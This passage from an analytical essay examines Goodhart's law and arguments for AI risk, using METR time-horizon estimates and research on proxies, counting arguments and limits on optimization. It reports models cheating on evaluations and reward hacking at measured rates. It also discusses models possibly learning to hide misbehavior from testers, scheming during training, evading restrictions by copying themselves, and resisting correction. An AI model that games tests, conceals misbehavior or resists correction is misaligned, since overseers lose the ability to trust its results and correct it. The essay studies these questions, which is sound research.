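| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is more than twenty times the lowest, but that gap does not measure the share of the model's successes that were illegitimate, because the effect of cheating also depends on which tasks the model cheats on. Suppose a model attempts 90 short tasks and 10 long ones, and cheats on 10% of the 100 attempts. If it cheats only on short tasks, counting those attempts as successes instead of failures raises its success rate on short tasks by 11 percentage points. If it cheats on all the long tasks, its success rate on them is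 0% or 100% depending on how the attempts are counted, and evaluators who discard the attempts have no data on long tasks.

METR's result resembles the second case. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the informative long tasks, so every usable attempt at those tasks must have involved cheating. A high score on those tasks was therefore no evidence of skill. METR's summary doesn't give the share of attempts that involved cheating across the whole test. The cheating rate can also depend on the prompts and the wording of the tasks, so one model's results on one set of tasks can't support a claim about most high scores.

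The figures also don't show what the model could have done without cheating. The 11.3-hour figure is too low if the model could have solved some of the tasks it cheated on, and too high if METR missed some cheating. METR considers none of the three estimates robust. It relied on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far beyond its competitors.

In November, METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), described capabilities as getting harder to measure. The update added tasks that take people far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). More long tasks should make the estimates steadier, but if a model cheats on many of them, evaluators still have to decide how to count those attempts.

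Models also differ greatly in how often they use a flaw. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports on tests that the company Gray Swan ran in 25 scenarios. The rate of reward hacking, meaning getting a high score without doing the task, ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. If the models faced the same scenarios, the number of flaws can hardly explain this gap. Even at the lowest rate, a model with 100 independent opportunities would have about a 55% chance of hacking at least once.

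A low rate of observed misbehavior is also ambiguous when the agent can conceal what it does. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehavior was overt enough for people to catch. It warned that if later models show much less visible misbehavior, they may have learned to evade detection, and that a test before release can't rule this out.

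## Which reading an argument for AI risk needs

A model that cheats on a test or hides a flaw is a problem for the people who rely on that model. Warnings about AI in general depend on a broader argument, which usually has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Developers will give AI systems a proxy for V, or the systems will learn one in training.
2. Most proxies fail under strong optimization.
3. Capable systems will optimize their proxies strongly.
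4. The likely result is therefore very bad by V.

There are fairly strong reasons to expect a proxy. Kovarik and colleagues point out that concepts such as happiness and being alive rest on abstractions that are hard to express in terms of fundamental physics, so any formal version will be imperfect. According to *Take Goodhart Seriously*, even a perfect formal version would not be enough, because a trained model never quite satisfies its objective. The model can represent only some functions, it learns from a finite sample, and its training ends before it reaches the best settings.

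### Filling in the argument

Suppose "most proxies fail" is a claim about proxies, meaning that for most U in some class the top-scoring outcome is bad. An argument for AI risk then needs three more premises. The first is that AI systems get their proxies from that class, with roughly the weights that make "most" true. The second is that they optimize hard enough to reach the top-scoring outcome or a nearby one that is equally bad. The third is that "bad" means very bad. By the worst-case standard, only 11% of the proxies in the million-option example fail.

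Even then, "most" may be too weak to show that failure is likely. If 60% of proxies fail under strong optimization and a system has an independent 70% chance of optimizing that strongly, the chance of failure is 42%.

The argument can sometimes work even if far fewer than "most" proxies fail. Suppose that only 5% of proxies fail, but a hundred companies each deploy a system with its own independently chosen proxy, and a single failure would be a disaster for everyone. The chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. If all the companies use the same proxy, the chance is 5%. So the risk depends on how many separate proxies are in use as well as on the share that fail.

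If "most" instead counts high-scoring outcomes, a system needs less optimization, because landing anywhere above the threshold t makes a bad outcome likely. But the claim has to be true of this system's proxy, and the system's choice among the high scorers has to resemble a random draw. The argument also needs a reason why nobody noticed the bad outcomes. If 60% of the outcomes above t are bad, a tester who looks at ten of them will find only good ones about once in 10,000 tries.

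The claim about extreme outcomes supplies that reason, because the bad outcomes lie above a score t* that the testers never reached. The argument then needs the premise that a capable system searches past the t* of its own proxy, not just that it optimizes "strongly".

An argument that most AI systems of some kind will end in disaster therefore needs a combination of these claims:

An argument for AI risk needs the claim that, for most proxies U that training produces and testers approve, the deployed system searches past t*(U) and selects a very bad outcome.

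Here "most" still refers to proxies, but only to those that get through training and testing. The claim about extreme outcomes has to hold for each of them at a level of optimization the system actually reaches.

### A hypothesis about virtually any goal

The hypothesis quoted earlier from Kovarik and colleagues, about virtually any goal specification pursued to the extreme, uses a different reading. "Virtually any" ranges over proxies, and "pursued to the extreme" refers to the top of each proxy's ranking. This is the claim about proxies, with "virtually any" in place of the weaker "most" and extinction as the standard of failure. It includes no t* and no level of optimization that a real system might reach. Someone can therefore accept it and still doubt that AI is dangerous, since *Formalising Catastrophic Goodhart* notes that hard enough optimization may be unreachable in practice.

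"Virtually" allows exceptions, such as the goal of shutting down at once or a goal that ranks all outcomes equally, but it doesn't specify a measure of how rare they are. Kovarik and colleagues deliberately leave the hypothesis loosely defined.

The paper examines an argument for the hypothesis that doesn't rely on counting goals. The argument is that a powerful agent with an imperfect goal has reasons to disrupt its surroundings, which people need to survive, because the agent can use almost anything as a resource. Attempts to restrict the agent fail because it can act through people, build or copy other agents, tamper with the restriction, or do something nobody foresaw. The paper compares the hypothesis to a conjecture by Alex Turner, an AI-safety researcher, that the best policies for unaligned goals tend to cause catastrophes because they seek power.

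If this is right, very different proxies can fail for the same reason, much as people with very different ambitions all want money. That would be a better reason to expect widespread failure than any count of possible goals, but it still relies on a claim about most goals. The argument needs the claim that most imperfect goals are best achieved by taking resources that people need, which is much stronger than the claim that most imperfect goals are easier to achieve with more resources.

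Kovarik and colleagues then ask what a formal model would have to include to test the argument. They compare this to a dispute about whether a rocket will miss the Moon because the Moon moves. A model of the flight can be wrong about many things and still be useful, but it can't leave out the Moon's motion. For the argument about extinction, they list these conditions:

- The things people care about are not basic labels in the model. If the agent simply chooses between "help" and "harm", the model leaves out the difficulty of specifying them.
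- The agent can change or dismantle nearly any part of its environment.
- Some outcome represents human extinction.
- The agent has at least one way around restrictions, such as other agents to act through or the ability to copy itself.
- The modelers have tried to make the model reasonably accurate.

To prove anything, experts would also need to be able to find nearly optimal strategies in the model and show that they are nearly optimal. The real world meets every condition on the list but not this additional one.

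None of the models in earlier sections meets all the conditions the argument needs. In the million-option example, each option's value is just a label. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model allows happiness itself to be one of the attributes. Gao and colleagues' chatbots write answers that can't rearrange the world, and none of those answers represents extinction. These models can test only parts of the argument, such as what happens to an attribute that the proxy omits. Kovarik and colleagues worry that any model that meets all the conditions may be too complicated to analyze, though they suggest studying the parts separately.

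### Do counts of proxies predict trained systems?

Anyone who argues for AI risk on the grounds that most possible proxies fail has to connect those proxies to the ones that training produces. Belrose and Pope's *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024) attacks the corresponding step in an argument about goals, which holds that AI systems will probably scheme because more of the possible goals lead to scheming than to honest good behavior. Scheming here means behaving well in training in order to pursue other goals later. The same objection applies to arguments that count proxies.

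Belrose and Pope answer with a parody. Suppose a neural network learns to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible answers for each. Nearly all the functions that fit the 992 examples are useless on the other pairs, and a random one would get only about 5,000 of them right. If counting functions were a good way to predict the result of training, training should almost always produce a useless network. But networks trained on this problem do generalize to new sums.

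Networks can do well in training and still fail on new data. Belrose and Pope describe work by Goldstein and colleagues, who deliberately trained networks to do this. These networks got almost everything right in training but were right less than 53% of the time on new data, where guessing would give 50%. Ordinary training passed close to many such networks but ended at one that was right 98.5% of the time on new data.

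This is strong evidence against predicting what proxy training will produce from how common such proxies are among all the functions that fit the data. It is much weaker evidence about extreme outcomes, because an accuracy of 98.5% is an average over ordinary inputs. The proxy in the million-option example scored about 99.99% of the options correctly, but the option it ranked highest was one it had scored wrongly.

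One of Belrose and Pope's own examples illustrates this. A hospital's planning program asks a language model for N plans and picks the one a classifier rates least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. Belrose and Pope expect that with a very large N the program would choose plans that fool the classifier, such as telling staff to keep cleaning the operating room and never operate. They doubt it would choose to hack a server or blackmail the hospital's managers, because such plans wouldn't best match the simple features that separate safe plans from risky ones in the data.

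A hospital that stops operating has failed badly compared with what it did before, so the example supports the claim that a learned proxy can fail under strong search. Belrose and Pope disagree with the argument for AI risk mainly about the kind of failure. They expect useless plans, but the argument depends on competent and dangerous ones.

Some replies to the essay defend counting but change what it counts. Steven Byrnes argues that counting and simplicity amount to the same thing. Suppose every program is 100 bits long. A rule that takes 20 bits to write leaves 80 bits free, so 2⁸⁰ programs follow it. A rule that takes 60 bits leaves 40 free, so the simpler rule has about a trillion times as many programs. If we count programs instead of functions, we should expect networks to generalize, because the rules of addition are much simpler than a list of random answers. But a simple goal may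 not be a good one, so this kind of counting can still favor bad proxies.

Another commenter goes further and claims that under every reasonable measure, most of the goals that fit the training data are not what people want. A critic replies that this would rule out many things that deep learning does well, such as chatbots following instructions in languages that their instruction training didn't cover. The critic also cites an experiment by Langosco and colleagues, who trained a program to collect a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the program learned to go right instead of learning to collect the coin. Moving the coin to random places in a couple of percent of the training episodes was enough to fix this, although countless strange rules would also have fitted those episodes.

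That result is encouraging for proxies whose faults show up in training. Byrnes' reply covers a harder case, a system capable enough to scheme. Such a system could do well in training with almost any goal, so its training scores would be weak evidence of which goal it has. The coin-collecting program was far too simple to scheme.

*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) objects that any such share depends on how one samples the goals, just as the restaurant's failure rate depended on the measure. One commenter answers that almost any natural way of sampling goals would still make friendly ones rare. The post's author compares this with DNA, where most of the possible sequences for an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse would probably produce a creature without legs, but evolution produces legs all the time. The open question is how hard it is to build a training process that produces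 safe goals as reliably as evolution produces legs.

The objection to counting therefore defeats the version of the claim in which "most" ranges over every proxy that fits the data, but it leaves a claim about trained proxies untested. Theorems that prove only that a catastrophic proxy exists can't settle that second claim. The 19.3% that Karwowski and colleagues measured can't settle it either, because it describes random rewards in small artificial worlds.

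### Does a trained system maximize its proxy?

The premise about strong optimization can refer to a training process that selects for U or to a trained system that itself searches for high U. Training can select for U without producing a system that tries to maximize it.

Suppose two apprentice cooks learn from a head chef who praises good soup. Ann comes to want praise, while Ben comes to want good soup. One day the chef has a cold and can taste only salt. Ann now has a reason to double the salt, while Ben has a reason to ask somebody else to taste the soup. Both may compare several recipes and choose the one they think best, but only Ann gains from an error in the chef's judgment. If a trained AI system is more like Ben, it isn't conducting a powerful search for flaws in its evaluator.

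Ben may also have learned the wrong thing. If the chef happened to praise salty soups during his training, he may believe that salty soup is good soup. He then has a proxy of his own, and becoming a more skillful cook won't correct it. The harm depends on the error. In the tradeoff example with x and y, optimizing a proxy that overrated x by a factor of two lost less than 3% of the attainable value, while optimizing one that ignored y lost 36%.

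A system that compares only a few plans can still produce strongly optimized results. Picking the best of three plans moves the result only about 0.6 bits from the distribution that the plans came from. But if training has already moved that distribution 20 bits toward high U, most of the optimization happened before the system compared any plans.

Developers also limit optimization routinely. They stop training early, and they often penalize a model for moving too far from an earlier version of itself. Belrose and Pope describe this penalty as a form of Bayesian updating, with the earlier model as the starting belief and the reward as evidence. The distribution that best balances reward against the penalty is

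Q(x) = P(x) × e^(U(x)/λ) / Z,

where P is the earlier model, λ is the weight of the penalty, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose ordinary answers score 0, and one answer in a million is worthless but scores 10. With λ = 1, the trained model gives the worthless answer about 2% of the time. With λ = 0.5, it gives that answer 99.8% of the time. A limit can therefore work well, but halving the penalty may be enough to undo it.

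The usual reply is that competition will loosen the limits. *Take Goodhart Seriously* points to the economic, scientific and military potential that drives leading laboratories toward more autonomous systems. Marklund and colleagues give a deeper reason why limits give up some of AI's benefits. The great promise of very capable AI is that it could do things people don't know how to do, such as curing cancer. A designer can't train for that by having the system imitate people, so the designer has to reward the result. They also note that such a system is dangerous because it is skilled. An agent that acted at random on a power company's software would do little damage, because even getting a change accepted takes skill.

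Competition does not always push companies to loosen the limits. Customers pay for V as far as they can judge it, so a company whose product visibly gets worse has a reason to tighten the limits again. Competitive pressure is most dangerous when customers can't see the failure, when it harms somebody else, or when it can't be reversed by the time it appears.

### A limit short of an unknown point

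*Take Goodhart Seriously* argues for limiting optimization because the point of failure is hard to locate. It treats the models that training could produce as the outcomes, and optimization as keeping an ever smaller fraction of them, those with the highest proxy scores. Drawing on El-Mhamdi and Hoang and on Majka and El-Mhamdi, the paper concludes that this harms the goal, V, when the gap between proxy and goal has a heavier tail than the goal. Because general-purpose systems can go wrong in many ways that a proxy does not rule out, the paper calls a harmful result a "plausible default".

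This argument uses all three claims. The theorems concern typical models above a threshold, the "default" is a claim about most proxies for general-purpose AI, and where failure occurs is a claim about extreme outcomes. The recommendation depends mainly on this last claim. A limit on optimization would come too late if weak optimization already led to bad results, and would be unnecessary if strong optimization never did.

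The evidence from tails is weaker than the paper suggests. Suppose V follows a bell curve and U = V + V³. The gap, V³, has a much heavier tail than V, but U rises whenever V does, so maximizing U also maximizes V. In the million-option example, by contrast, no error is larger than 1, yet maximizing U still ruins the result. The paper acknowledges that the theorems cover only particular families of distributions. A review of *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* makes the related objection that the simplest of these models implausibly treats the error as independent of V, when people usually worry about proxies that behave differently in different situations.

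The paper also argues that nobody can know what happens in the tails, because nobody can write V as a formula. But people can often judge an outcome without a formula. Gao and colleagues found the peak for their proxies by measuring a stand-in for V as optimization increased. Going past the peak to find it is acceptable if one can then return to less optimization.

The paper therefore also needs the premise that one can't go back. It argues that a capable agent will tend to resist correction, because controls on its behavior rule out some of the highest-scoring options, and that the resulting loss of control would be irreversible. If so, measuring V along the way gives no protection once the system is capable enough to resist.

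The paper also suggests stopping early to leave a safety margin, or restricting how complex a model can be. But nobody can measure a safety margin without knowing where the proxy starts to fail. Partial knowledge can help, since Karwowski and colleagues' stopping rule needs only an upper limit on the angle between U and V, though it gives up some reward. Without such knowledge, the most defensible limit is the highest level of optimization that people have already tried with acceptable results. That supports raising optimization slowly and checking at each step, rather than setting any particular cap.

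### The variants compared

Garrabrant's four variants support different parts of the argument for AI risk, and different evidence would count against each. The last row covers the general claim about proxies, which doesn't depend on any one variant.

| Variant | What "most" ranges over | Standard of failure it supports | Extra premise an argument for AI risk needs | Evidence that would count against it |
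|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regressional | High-scoring outcomes of one proxy | The outcome's own score. With heavy-tailed errors, strong selection may also be no better than a random pick | Average outcomes are already very bad, or large errors favor bad outcomes | Errors are light-tailed and independent of V |
| Extremal | Outcomes above t* on one proxy | The best available outcome, or the baseline if outcomes above t* are bad enough | The system searches past t*, testers did not, and people can't undo the harm | V keeps rising up to the level of optimization that the system will reach |
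| Causal | Ways of raising U, though the easiest one matters most | The baseline, if the easiest way wastes resources or does damage | The system takes the easiest way, and the harm is large | The easiest ways of raising U also raise V |
| Adversarial | Nothing, because one flaw is enough | The baseline, or the worst possible outcome if the agent's goal is opposed to V | An agent can find and use the flaw, and prefers to | Capable agents leave flaws alone even when they believe that nobody is checking |
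| Any proxy, pursued to the extreme | Proxies | Whatever the top outcomes are like, up to extinction | Training produces proxies like those in the count, and the system gets close to the top | Repeated training mostly produces proxies whose top outcomes are good |
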